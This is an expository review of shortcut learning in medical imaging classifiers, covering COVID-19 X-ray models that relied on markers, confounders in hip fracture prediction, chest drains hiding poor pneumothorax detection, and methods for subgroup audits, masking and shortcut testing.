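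The model did very well on held-out images from this dataset but lost half of its predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues had assembled the Spanish images as a fairer test, since the positives and negatives came from the same region and the same research team had published them. But a model trained on the Spanish images also lost much of its performance when tested on the first dataset. The Spanish negatives came from one hospital, while the positives came from several hospitals and from a different period.

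The team checked some other possible explanations for the drop. Simpler models, which might have been less prone to picking up stray details, had the same drop. The team also checked whether the task itself had changed, since images in published papers probably show obvious disease, while the Spanish positives were identified only by a laboratory test and might have had clear lungs. The drop remained when the team counted only the Spanish patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

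To see what the models relied on, DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also laterality markers, arrows drawn on the images in the original papers, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. The team also trained a separate network to turn negative X-rays into images resembling positive ones, and the reverse. This network made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but also added and removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders.

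Highlighted pixels are only a hint of what a model uses, so the team also altered the images directly. When they swapped the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Few or none of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These results come from individual images and are a poor guide to the average patient, but they show that the model responded to features unrelated to infection.

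Removing the markers would not have been enough, because contrast and sharpness can also act as shortcuts. They are difficult to remove because signs of disease also appear as differences in contrast. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) took 46,894 normal chest X-rays, altered the contrast or sharpness of a random half, and trained networks to tell the halves apart. Because the training images showed no disease, the networks could learn only the alteration. When tested on COVIDx, a public COVID-19 collection with images from many places, the sharpness network separated positives from negatives with an AUROC of 0.84, and the contrast network with 0.81.

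A COVID-19 model trained on COVIDx had an AUROC of 1.00 on COVIDx test images and between 0.57 and 0.61 on three outside collections. A second model was trained on images from Henry Ford Health, where the positives and negatives came from the same hospitals over the same months. It had an AUROC of 0.78 internally and between 0.75 and 0.79 on the same outside collections. A developer comparing only the internal scores would have chosen the first model, which did worse on all three outside collections.

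One of those outside collections came from the same Spanish project that supplied DeGrave's positives. Zhang's version had both positives and negatives from the project's 11 hospitals, and the contrast and sharpness networks barely distinguished them (AUROCs of 0.56 and 0.47). This suggests that the problem with DeGrave's Spanish dataset was largely the choice of negatives, though these two networks would not have detected differences in markers or posture.

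### External test sets that share the cue

The usual remedy for an inflated internal score is external validation, which means testing the model at another hospital. The COVID-19 and pneumonia models show why this is worth doing, but it can miss a shortcut if the new hospital's images contain the same cue.

Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for 80% of patients with pneumonia and 30% of patients without pneumonia. A model that detects only whether the machine was portable would have an AUROC of 0.75. It would score about the same at any hospital with similar habits, and most hospitals use portable machines for patients who cannot get up. The model would therefore look robust, even though it would miss pneumonia in patients X-rayed on a fixed machine.

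DeGrave and colleagues found that this was possible in their data. Networks trained to recognize a patient's sex or the direction of the beam in one dataset also recognized them well in the other, and positives and negatives differed in shoulder position in both. The half of the performance that survived the external test could therefore come partly from shortcuts. They conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the performance. Their argument that shortcuts contributed is convincing, but the size of the contribution is a judgment, because they showed that the datasets shared these cues without measuring how much each one contributed.

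Zech and colleagues had raised the same concern about cues that reflect common medical practice. Their example was the chest drain, a tube used to treat a collapsed lung, which therefore appears in many X-rays labeled with that condition. A model that relies on the tube might do well in many hospitals and still fail in an emergency department, where patients have not yet been treated.

The choice of external hospital therefore matters more than the number of hospitals. All of the Indiana X-rays came from outpatients, so a model that only recognized portable scans would have done little better than guessing there. The model trained on both hospitals scored 0.815 in Indiana, which is better evidence that it had learned something about lungs than a similar score on inpatients in another city would have been.

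A fall in external performance can also have causes other than a shortcut. Curators in Indiana labeled the X-rays by hand after reading the reports, while the NIH and Mount Sinai used different automatic systems. The patients also differed in age and severity. Any of these differences could lower the AUROC. Zech and colleagues point out that external performance can even be higher than internal performance, for example if the model was trained on noisy labels and the new hospital selected clear cases.

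### Hip fractures and matched test sets

Researchers can also test for shortcuts within the same hospital by changing which patients the model has to tell apart. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) did this in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, using 23,557 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai system, about 3% of them with a fracture. For each image, they also had five facts about the patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and any recent fall) and 14 about the hospital's process, such as the scanner, department, technician and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

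In this hospital, the team's image-only model predicted hip fracture with an AUROC of 0.78, and a model that used only patient facts reached 0.79. A model that used only the process variables known when the technician took the X-ray reached 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it. A model with all three kinds of input reached 0.91.

The image model could also have been using those circumstances, because they were detectable in the images. Badgeley and colleagues trained networks to predict each of the 19 patient and process variables from the image, and all of them did better than chance. The networks predicted whether the order was a priority with an AUROC of 0.79.

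To find out how much this mattered, the team built new test sets that combined the same 207 X-rays with fractures with different fracture-free X-rays. When the fracture-free X-rays were chosen at random, the model's AUROC was 0.77. The team then matched each fracture X-ray to a fracture-free one with similar values on certain variables, so that those variables could no longer separate the two groups. Matching on age and sex left the AUROC at 0.76, matching on all five patient variables reduced it to 0.67, and matching on patient and process variables together reduced it to 0.52 (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). Because the fractures were the same in every test set, a model that recognized them should have kept most of its score.

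*SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026), which describes software for detecting shortcuts, misreports this study as a case of "scanner identity predicting hip fracture labels with perfect accuracy." The AUROC of 1.00 in the original paper is for identifying the scanner from the image, and only between the two most common scanners. The process variables, which include the scanner, predicted fracture with an AUROC of 0.89, so the scanner alone could not have predicted it perfectly. Elsewhere in the same paper, Cajas and colleagues write that the scanner model can "strongly predict" fracture, which is closer to the evidence.

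The fall to 0.52 came from a simple model, which Badgeley and colleagues used so that they could compare many models quickly. They shrank each X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels, ran it through a network trained on everyday photographs and reduced the output to ten numbers. Only 572 of the training images showed a fracture. They repeated the matching test on a stronger model, which Gale and colleagues had built with images from emergency patients in Adelaide. Its AUROC was 0.99 both before and after matching, so the fall to 0.52 doesn't show that neural networks can't detect fractures.

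Gale's model had about twice as many training images, and 12% of them had fractures. It also first found the hip joint and cropped the X-ray to it at high resolution, which removed the edges of the picture. Badgeley and colleagues had fewer variables to match on in Adelaide, so the test there was less strict. Still, the contrast suggests that a model's reliance on the hospital's process depends on how developers build it and collect its data.

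Reliance on these variables can also cause problems at the hospital where the model was trained. A radiologist who knows that a patient has fallen may treat the model's score as separate evidence. If the score already reflects the fall, she counts the fall twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's score with the patient and process data as though they were independent. The combination had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for a model trained on the images and the other data together. The loss in ranking is small, but double counting also makes risk estimates too extreme, which AUROC does not measure.

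### Diet from knee X-rays

In these studies the images contained real signs of the disease, and the dispute was over how much the models used them. Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling (2024) chose outcomes for which no such signs should exist. They trained networks to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans from knee X-rays collected by the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study.

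Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an account from the researchers' own institution, describes the networks' accuracy as surprising, while *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026), a critique of the language people use about AI, calls it moderate. The critique adds that the networks' saliency maps were spurious. A map highlighting part of a knee can make a prediction seem to have an anatomical basis even when none is plausible.

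Knee X-rays probably predict bean eating partly because they reveal the clinical center. In earlier work on the same X-rays, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a network that identified the center with over 95% accuracy, and found that patients and their outcomes differed considerably between centers. Eating habits presumably differ as well. Weight and age may also explain some of the link, since both affect knees and diet.

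Hill's team tried to remove the cues, with little success. According to Dartmouth Health, when the team prevented a model from learning one cue, the model learned another that it had previously ignored, and a network could also predict the year of the X-ray. Similarly, in the COVID-19 studies, the shoulders and the sharpness of the image are still available to a model after the markers are removed. A developer who removes known cues one at a time cannot know whether others remain.

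If a network can predict from a knee X-ray whether a patient likes beans, then a good held-out score for predicting a new disease from an X-ray is not enough to show that the disease is visible in the image.

### Chest X-ray models in 2025 and 2026

Zech's pneumonia models and DeGrave's COVID-19 models used DenseNet-121, an older network design from 2017. Many current systems instead start from encoders, which are large networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other models to use.

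Recent studies still find shortcut learning in models that read chest X-rays. *Mask of Truth* (2025) reports strong evidence of it in convolutional networks, the family that includes DenseNet, from experiments that hid parts of the images. *RoentMod* (2026), which describes a system for editing chest X-rays to expose shortcuts, lists differences between hospitals, and between intensive care and outpatient images, among the well-established causes.

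The evidence on newer encoders is less direct. Cajas and colleagues used two public chest X-ray collections to test whether the output of several encoders, including RAD-DINO and MedSigLIP, contained information about sex, age and race. They did not test for scanner or hospital. Three of their 13 detection methods gave false positives on artificial data that contained no shortcut. Of the other ten, between two and five detected each trait, depending on the encoder and the collection. This suggests that the output of current encoders still contains information about these traits. It doesn't establish that a diagnostic model built on the encoders would use that information, or how much such a model would depend on the scanner.

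Developers also continue to test on the kind of data that misled the early COVID-19 models. In *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to make chest X-ray models less dependent on irrelevant features. Their method penalizes a network during training if it concentrates on areas outside the lungs or depends too heavily on brightness, texture or shape alone. It raised the F1 score, which combines PPV and sensitivity, of a DenseNet-121 from 0.899 to 0.931.

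Their training and test images both came from the COVID-19 Radiography Database, which combines X-rays from hospitals and datasets in several countries. They do not say whether the COVID-19 and normal images share sources. If they don't, differences in contrast and sharpness within the lungs could still reveal the diagnosis. The team also enlarged the smaller classes with flipped, rotated and blurred copies, and they describe this step before describing the split into training and test sets. Unless they kept each copy in the same set as its original, some test images would be altered versions of training images. An improvement measured this way may be genuine, but confirming it would require COVID-19 and normal images from the same hospital, outside the database.

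## Chest drains, hidden subgroups and subgroup audits

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and it can make the lung collapse. Doctors often diagnose it from a chest X-ray. *Deep learning detection and quantification of pneumothorax* lists the usual responses as watching the patient, drawing off the air with a needle or inserting a chest drain. The drain is a tube through the chest wall, and it is visible on X-rays taken while it is in place.

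Many past X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" therefore show patients whom doctors had already treated with a chest drain. Like a troponin order, the drain is there only because a clinician has already acted. As Zech and colleagues warned, a network can score well on these X-rays by recognizing the drain. It may then miss a collapsed lung in a new patient who has no drain. That patient needs the diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, whereas a patient with a working drain is in much less danger.

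A model that found untreated cases would be useful because human readers miss some cases and may report others late. *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays* cites studies in which readers found 83% to 86% of cases on average. At the Munich hospital studied in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer et al., 2021), radiologists took an average of an hour and a half to report an X-ray that showed a pneumothorax.

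### Hidden stratification

Hidden stratification occurs when a model performs poorly on an unlabeled subgroup but a good overall average hides it. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) expected it in subgroups that are rare, badly labeled or hard to see, and in subgroups that lack a feature the model relies on, such as a chest drain.

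"Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging" describes three ways to find hidden subgroups. In schema completion, experts decide beforehand which subgroups matter and label them in the test data. In error auditing, someone looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern. In algorithmic measurement, software sorts the images into groups and compares their error rates.

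The team began with CIFAR-100, a collection of everyday photographs in 20 broad classes, each with five subclasses. When they removed three quarters of the dolphins from the training data, accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, but accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%.

Medical imaging models can perform poorly on some subgroups even when their average performance is excellent. The Adelaide hip fracture model, which kept its AUROC of 0.99 in Badgeley's matching test, detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. A network tested on MURA, a public collection of bone and joint X-rays labeled normal or abnormal, had an AUROC of 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images with metal implants and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease.

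A radiologist found the drain problem through an error audit, reviewing the mistakes of a DenseNet-121 that Zech had trained on the NIH chest X-rays. Many of the pneumothorax cases the model had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labeled the test images for drains. The AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. A hospital that saw only the overall figure would have overestimated how well the model detects pneumothorax in untreated patients.

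### Why the average hides the weak group

Because AUROC compares pairs of patients, one with the condition and one without, the overall figure is an average weighted by the size of each subgroup of positives, provided that the same negatives serve as the comparison for every subgroup:

overall AUROC = (share with drains × AUROC with drains) + (share without drains × AUROC without drains)

Suppose 80% of the positives have chest drains, and the model's AUROC is 0.95 for them and 0.70 for the other 20%. The overall AUROC is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. It would still be 0.86 if the model did no better than chance (0.50) on the positives without drains.

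Rueckel's data show the same thing in a real hospital. An early version of the team's software, Algorithm 1, had an AUROC of 0.767 for 507 pneumothorax cases with a tube and 0.601 for 170 without one. The weighted average is

(507 × 0.767 + 170 × 0.601) / 677 ≈ 0.725

and the published overall AUROC is 0.726.

Oakden-Rayner's figures fit the formula less well. The paper reports drains in 80% of the pneumothorax cases, which would make the overall AUROC 0.91 rather than 0.87. A share of about 60% would give 0.87. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) count drains in 63% of the pneumothorax images in the NIH collection's official test set, though Oakden-Rayner's team may have used different images or compared the subgroups with different negatives. The discrepancy affects the average more than the finding,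 since the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 doesn't depend on how many patients are in each group.

### Later studies of the drain

Other teams have found the same gap with new labels and new images. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained networks on CheXpert, a large public collection from Stanford, and tested them on both CheXpert and NIH images. They kept the same number of positives and negatives in each test and changed only how many of the positives had drains. The table compares their results with Oakden-Rayner's and with those for two versions of Rueckel's software.

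| Model | Test X-rays | Overall AUROC | With drains | Without drains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 trained on NIH images | NIH | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| DenseNet-121 trained on CheXpert | CheXpert | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| The same CheXpert model | NIH | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Algorithm 1 | Munich | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Algorithm 2 | Munich | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

When Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues increased the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 images, the gap on CheXpert shrank only from 0.10 to 0.08.

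Another possible explanation for these gaps is that the cases without drains are harder to see, because doctors often leave a small pneumothorax alone. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that this could have exaggerated their result. Rueckel's team recorded the size of each pneumothorax. About 40% were under a centimeter deep, both in patients with drains and in those without, and large ones were slightly more common in those without. Size therefore can't explain much of the gap in Munich.

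Measured performance also depends on which patients serve as negatives. About 13% of the Munich patients without a pneumothorax had a chest tube too. When Rueckel and colleagues compared these patients with untreated pneumothorax patients, Algorithm 1 could no longer tell the groups apart. Its AUROC reached 0.86 in the easiest comparison, between pneumothorax patients with tubes and patients with healthy lungs and no tubes.

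Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, tested an extreme version of this comparison. They built a training set from CheXpert in which three quarters of the patients with a pneumothorax had drains, compared with one quarter of the other patients. A DenseNet-121 trained on this set separated patients with both a pneumothorax and a drain from patients with neither almost perfectly (AUROC 0.995). When it had to separate patients with a pneumothorax but no drain from patients with a drain but no pneumothorax, its AUROC was 0.226, so it gave the higher score to the patient with the drain in about 77% of pairs. This stress test used a deliberately skewed collection and only 100 test images, so it is weak evidence of how often a hospital's model would make that mistake. Kina and Petersen also found signs of the shortcut in a classifier built on MedImageInsight,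 a recent general-purpose medical image encoder. The classifier overestimated the risk of patients with drains and underestimated the risk of those without.

Pedersen and colleagues tested MedCLIP, a network trained on X-rays and written reports together. They added a simple classifier to it and measured an AUROC of 0.839 on the NIH test images overall, 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for patients without. That gap of 0.028 is not comparable to Oakden-Rayner's 0.17, because Pedersen's team sorted the negatives by drain as well as the positives. If everyone in a group has a drain, the drain cannot help a model rank them, so even a model that relies heavily on drains could show a small gap.

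Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested commercial software from the Australian company Annalise.ai on 2,557 chest X-ray studies. It detected simple pneumothorax (the kind that has not pushed the heart and windpipe aside) about as well in patients without a drain (AUROC 0.986) as overall (0.981). The software was trained to report 124 findings, including drains, and Seah and colleagues think that labeling these separately protected it from relying on drains. They didn't train a comparison model without those labels, so this explanation is plausible but untested. Annalise.ai funded the study and employed most of the team, and the test images came from the same population as the training images. Still, the result is evidence that a model can detect untreated pneumothorax well, and that the gap in the other studies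 isn't an unavoidable limit of X-rays.

### How to run a subgroup audit

A subgroup audit measures a model's performance separately in defined groups of patients or images. It starts with a list of things that staff do, or places they send patients, once they suspect the condition. For pneumothorax, the list would include drains and the patient's position, since staff often X-ray injured patients lying down. Seah and colleagues added broken ribs and air under the skin, which often accompany a pneumothorax. A simple model that doesn't use the image can suggest more candidates. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget and colleagues reached an average AUROC of 0.70 for pneumothorax using only the patient's birth year, sex and the X-ray view. The view belongs on the list because it partly reflects whether the patient could stand.

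Somebody then has to label these features in the test images, negatives as well as positives. The much larger training set doesn't need these labels, and not every label requires a radiologist. For *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (2023), Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues had two people without medical training study guidelines and then mark drains in 3,709 NIH images. Both were certain about 3,543 of them. Software trained on their labels identified drains with an AUROC of about 0.90 on images labeled by a radiologist. Cheplygina and colleagues nonetheless advise against using non-expert labels to claim that one algorithm is better than another.

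Labeling drains by software takes even less work but is less reliable. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) trained a drain detector on labels extracted from radiology reports, ran it on the NIH images and closely reproduced Oakden-Rayner's result. The detector in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) found every drain in its held-out images, with 97.1% accuracy, but nobody checked the labels it then gave to other collections. Pedersen and colleagues examined five automatically labeled images and found that the software had missed a drain in three. Their software also reported drains in 46% of the NIH test images without pneumothorax. In Rueckel's data the share was only 13%, even though the patients were too ill to sit up, so many of the 46% are probably false alarms.

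Errors in labeling drains tend to make the performance gap look smaller. Suppose a model's AUROC is 0.95 on images with drains and 0.70 on images without, and a fifth of the images in the "no drain" group contain one. The measured AUROC for that group would be 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.75.

Before running the model, the team should write down the subgroups, the negatives for each comparison and the drop in performance that would count as a failure. Otherwise, the team can easily choose the groupings that look best. Seah and colleagues set the limit at 0.05 below the overall AUROC and tested whether each subgroup's confidence interval stayed above it. They also widened the intervals to allow for eight comparisons. With 20 independent subgroups and ordinary 95% intervals, about one would miss the true value by chance, on average.

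The report should give the number of positives and negatives in each group, the AUROC with its interval, and the sensitivity at the cutoff the hospital will use. Sensitivity matters because a model can rank patients well but still fail to flag many with an untreated pneumothorax if the cutoff is too high. Many collections contain several X-rays of the same person (the NIH's 112,120 images come from 30,805 patients). Ten images of one patient with a drain are much weaker evidence than images of ten such patients, so the intervals should be calculated by patient rather than by image.

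The last step is to look through the errors for groups that nobody listed, as Oakden-Rayner's team did. Any group found this way needs confirmation on new images, because the auditor picked it for the model's bad performance, and some of that may be luck.

### How many patients a subgroup needs

The patients who matter most are often few. Hanley and McNeil's formula, a standard approximation, shows how uncertain an AUROC is when positives are scarce. If the negatives are so numerous that they add almost no uncertainty, the standard error for n positives is approximately

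√[(Q − A²) / n], where Q = 2A² / (1 + A)

Here A is the AUROC, and Q is the formula's estimate of the chance that one random positive outscores two random negatives. With A = 0.80 and 40 positives, Q is 0.711 and A² is 0.64, so the standard error is √((0.711 − 0.64) / 40), or 0.042. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 0.08, on either side of 0.80, from 0.72 to 0.88.

An audit with 40 untreated patients could therefore find an AUROC of 0.80 when the true value was a worrying 0.73 or a reassuring 0.87. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many positives, or 160, and adding negatives would not help. Rueckel's team had 170 patients without tubes, and their interval for Algorithm 1 was 0.555 to 0.647, narrow enough to rule out good performance.

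A hospital that sees few untreated cases can combine several years of X-rays or work with other hospitals. If it still has only a handful, it should publish the model's results for them with the wide confidence interval. "No significant difference" in a group of 15 patients is almost no evidence that the model works for them. Leaving the group out of the audit because it is small hides the problem again.

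### Automated slice discovery

Labeling works only for features that someone has thought of. Automated slice discovery looks for subgroups, or slices, on which the model performs poorly, without needing them labeled first. It usually starts by grouping images with similar embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network produces from each image. Software then checks whether the model makes unusually many errors in any group, and a person looks for what the images in that group have in common. Cajas and colleagues name GEORGE and Domino as two methods of this kind.

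Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version, k-means clustering. It places a chosen number of centers among the embeddings, assigns each image to the nearest center, and moves each center to the average of its images. It repeats the last two steps until the centers barely move. They used between two and five centers and compared a group with many errors to one with few. To test the method, they measured how common six known subgroups were in each group.

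| Known subgroup | Share of the high-error group | Share of the low-error group |
|---|---|---|
| Drains, among pneumothorax X-rays | 17% | 84% |
| Bears, among carnivores | 36% | 6% |
| Forests, among outdoor scenes | 36% | 8% |
| Lamps, among household objects | 28% | 12% |
| Metal implants, among abnormal bone X-rays | 29% | 26% |
| Degenerative disease, among abnormal bone X-rays | 12% | 8% |

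A radiologist who looked at the two groups of pneumothorax X-rays would probably notice the drains. The bears, forests and lamps were more common among the errors but still a minority of them, so an auditor could easily overlook them. The method failed on the bone X-rays, even though the network's AUROC differed by 0.22 between implants and degenerative disease.

It might not have found the drains in another network either. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues mapped one CheXpert model's embeddings in two dimensions, and the pneumothorax images with and without drains largely overlapped. A two-dimensional map can hide a separation that exists in the full embeddings, but the overlap suggests that a large gap in AUROC need not produce separate clusters.

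*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points to a more basic problem with slice discovery. Training tends to make a network discard variation irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as small differences in how staff acquired the image. Those differences can still cause errors, but clustering the embeddings won't reveal differences that the embeddings no longer record. Slice discovery is a useful addition to a list of treatments and care settings, but failing to find a subgroup where the model performs poorly is weak evidence that none exists.

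### Why age, sex and race are not enough

Many audits compare performance by age, sex and race, partly because hospitals already record them. These comparisons can expose unfair differences, but they can miss a model's reliance on chest drains. The model described earlier has an AUROC of 0.95 for patients with drains and 0.70 for those without. If 80% of the men and 80% of the women with a pneumothorax have drains, and the model otherwise works equally well for both sexes, its AUROC is 0.90 for each sex. An audit by sex then finds no disparity, even though the model performs much worse for untreated patients of both sexes.

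In Pedersen's study, for example, MedCLIP's AUROC on the NIH images did not differ notably between men and women, so an audit by sex would have given no reason to look at chest drains.

If doctors treat the groups differently, a demographic audit may detect the problem but point to the wrong cause. Suppose only 60% of the women have drains, and the model's AUROC for women therefore falls to 0.85 while the men's stays at 0.90. Developers might respond by collecting more X-rays of women, but if those had the same mix of treated and untreated patients, the model could still rely on the drain. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found higher AUROCs for women and suggest that this difference may interact with the drains. Splitting each sex by drain status would test this, but it would make already small groups smaller.

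Hospital databases rarely record whether a drain was visible in an image. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes more generally that clinically important failures do not always follow the attributes available to developers, and that training methods designed to protect the worst-performing subgroup generally need labels for its members, or at least an approximation of them. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* asks for test datasets that identify subsets by medical characteristics and scanning equipment as well as by demographics. For pneumothorax, the most useful addition would be a yes-or-no column recording whether a drain is visible.

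## Testing a model for shortcuts and removing them

A developer who finds that a chest X-ray model does worse on patients without drains still has to find out why. Three claims are easy to confuse but need different tests: that the model's internal representation contains information about drains, that the model uses this information to make predictions, and that using it harms performance where the hospital intends to use the model.

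| Claim | Test | Example | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cue can be decoded | Freeze the model and train a simple classifier to recover the cue from its embeddings | Recovering a patient's age from a model that detects lung disease | Whether the predictions depend on the cue |
| The model uses the cue | Change the cue, or how strongly the model encodes it, and see whether the predictions change | DeGrave's swap of laterality markers | Whether the dependence matters for patients |
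| Using the cue does harm | Measure performance in the intended setting, especially where the cue is absent or misleading | Oakden-Rayner's comparison of cases with and without drains | Which feature caused the failure |

A model can only use a cue that its representation contains, but the representation may contain a cue without it affecting the model's predictions. Using a cue can also be reasonable. Age, for example, affects the risk of many diseases, so using it may legitimately make a model more accurate.

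### Decoding a cue from embeddings

To test whether a model's embeddings contain a patient's age, researchers freeze the model and train a linear predictor, called a probe, to estimate age from them. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues did this in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) with models trained on the NIH chest X-rays. For a model that detects effusion (fluid around the lungs), the probe's estimates were off by 11.9 years on average. Guessing the average age for everyone gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained specifically to predict age had an error of 6.4 years. The effusion model's embeddings therefore contained some information about age.

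ShortKit-ML, the software that Cajas and colleagues describe, combines probes with other tests on embeddings. It doesn't need access to the rest of the model, which is useful when a hospital buys a finished encoder. The team tried 12 of the software's methods on artificial embeddings with a planted shortcut of known strength. Five methods flagged a weak shortcut, and eight flagged a strong one. Requiring at least seven methods to agree eliminated false alarms but would have missed the weak shortcut.

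On real chest X-rays, the probes easily detected sex but failed to detect race. Cajas and colleagues think race is encoded more diffusely and warn that an audit using only probes could wrongly clear a model. But their evidence that race was present is weak. The methods that most often flagged a trait were one based on clustering, one based on frequencies, and the three that raise false alarms on every dataset. The frequency method also raised false alarms every time on artificial embeddings of 512 numbers, and RAD-DINO's embeddings are longer, at 768 numbers.

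The probes may have missed race because the samples were small, at most 2,000 images from each collection. Yang, Zhang and colleagues did recover race from disease models when they used a similar linear method on a much larger collection (*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, 2024).

### Hiding the lungs

Masking tests whether a model can still make a diagnosis when researchers hide the part of the image that a doctor would need. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget and colleagues studied five conditions using 93,203 chest X-rays from the Spanish PadChest collection. They hid the lungs by covering either their exact shape or a rectangle around them, and they also made images that showed only the lungs. They trained a DenseNet-121 on each version of the images and tested each model on all versions.

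The model trained and tested without the rectangle had an AUROC of at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model using only birth year, sex and the X-ray view reached 0.72 and 0.60. The edges of the images therefore contained information about the diagnosis beyond these three facts.

That result shows only that the cues were available. To see whether an ordinary model used them, the team took the model trained on complete X-rays and tested it on the masked ones. For all five conditions, it did better on images without lungs than on images with only lungs. On images showing only the exact outline of the lungs, it performed close to chance or worse for three of the conditions, including effusion and pneumonia.

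Some information outside the lungs is medically relevant. The heart stays visible when only the lungs are hidden, and fluid can collect outside the lung outline. A cut-out pair of lungs also looks unlike anything in the model's training data, which could itself lower the model's score. As a check, the team showed a radiology resident a sample of the images. With the lungs hidden, the resident found two of 35 cases of disease, one of them an enlarged heart that was still visible. The models were probably relying on features that a radiologist would not use.

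Those features did not generalize well to another hospital. On complete images from the NIH, the models trained on images without lungs had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.63, depending on the condition, compared with 0.56 to 0.72 for the models trained on complete images. The comparison is imperfect because the NIH images included lungs, which were absent from the first group's training images.

### Right region, wrong feature

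Sourget and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, using models that detect glaucoma. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly by examining the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and comparing its size with that of the cup, the hollow at its center. The AUROC was 0.68 on complete photographs, 0.78 on the disc alone, 0.58 with the outline of the disc hidden, and 0.44 with a rectangle around the disc hidden. Unlike the chest X-ray results, these are what one would expect if the models relied on the optic disc.

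The team then slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma images only. This raised the AUROC of the model trained on discs alone to 1.0, so the model was responding to size. Disc size by itself isn't a sign of glaucoma, and it varies between populations, so a model that relies on it could do worse in groups with few patients in the training data.

A heat map would not have revealed this. Sourget and colleagues used SHAP, a method that hides patches of an image and estimates how much each one contributes to the prediction. It highlighted the optic disc, as a doctor would hope, but the disc would be highlighted whether the model used its overall size or the proportion taken up by the cup. SHAP also highlighted the edges of the photographs, which differed between the three cameras.

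Heat maps work better for small, recognizable cues. On the chest X-rays, SHAP highlighted pacemakers as well as the heart when the model detected an enlarged heart. A scanner's noise or contrast affects the whole image, so a map has no particular spot to highlight.

### Varying how strongly a model encodes age

Brown and colleagues developed a test, which they call shortcut testing or ShorT, that changes the model itself. They define a shortcut as an effect of a trait such as age that makes performance less equal between patients without considerably improving it overall. The test works as follows:

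1. Give the effusion model a second output that predicts age, so that both outputs share the same internal layers.
2. Train many versions, changing how the age output affects the shared layers. A positive setting makes them encode more about age, and a negative one makes them encode less. Brown and colleagues used 25 settings and trained five models at each, for a total of 125.
3. Freeze each model and use a probe to measure how much its embeddings reveal about age.
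4. Measure how much the model's sensitivity and false alarm rate change with the patient's age.
5. Check whether models that encode more about age also have larger performance gaps.

If the gap grows and shrinks with the encoding, the model is probably using age as a shortcut. If it stays the same, the cause is probably something else.

The team also changed the training data to check whether the test responded as it should. In one version they removed some patients so that those with effusion were on average 11.2 years older than those without, and in another they balanced the ages. The table also shows two other tasks, with signs set so that a positive correlation means more encoding goes with a larger gap.

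| Task and trait | Rank correlation | p-value | Shortcut found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion and age, original data | 0.22 | 0.016 | Yes |
| Effusion and age, biased data | 0.67 | below 0.001 | Yes |
| Effusion and age, balanced data | −0.12 | 0.22 | No |
| Enlarged heart and race | 0.47 | below 0.001 | Yes |
| Acne and age | 0.18 | 0.07 | No |

The acne result is surprising because patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and its performance differed by up to 53% per decade of age. Brown and colleagues suggest that acne may look different in older patients, or that the labels may be less reliable for some groups. If so, collecting more images of older patients might help more than removing information about age. But the correlation for acne (0.18) is close to the one that counted as a shortcut in the original effusion data (0.22),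 so the test doesn't rule out a weak shortcut.

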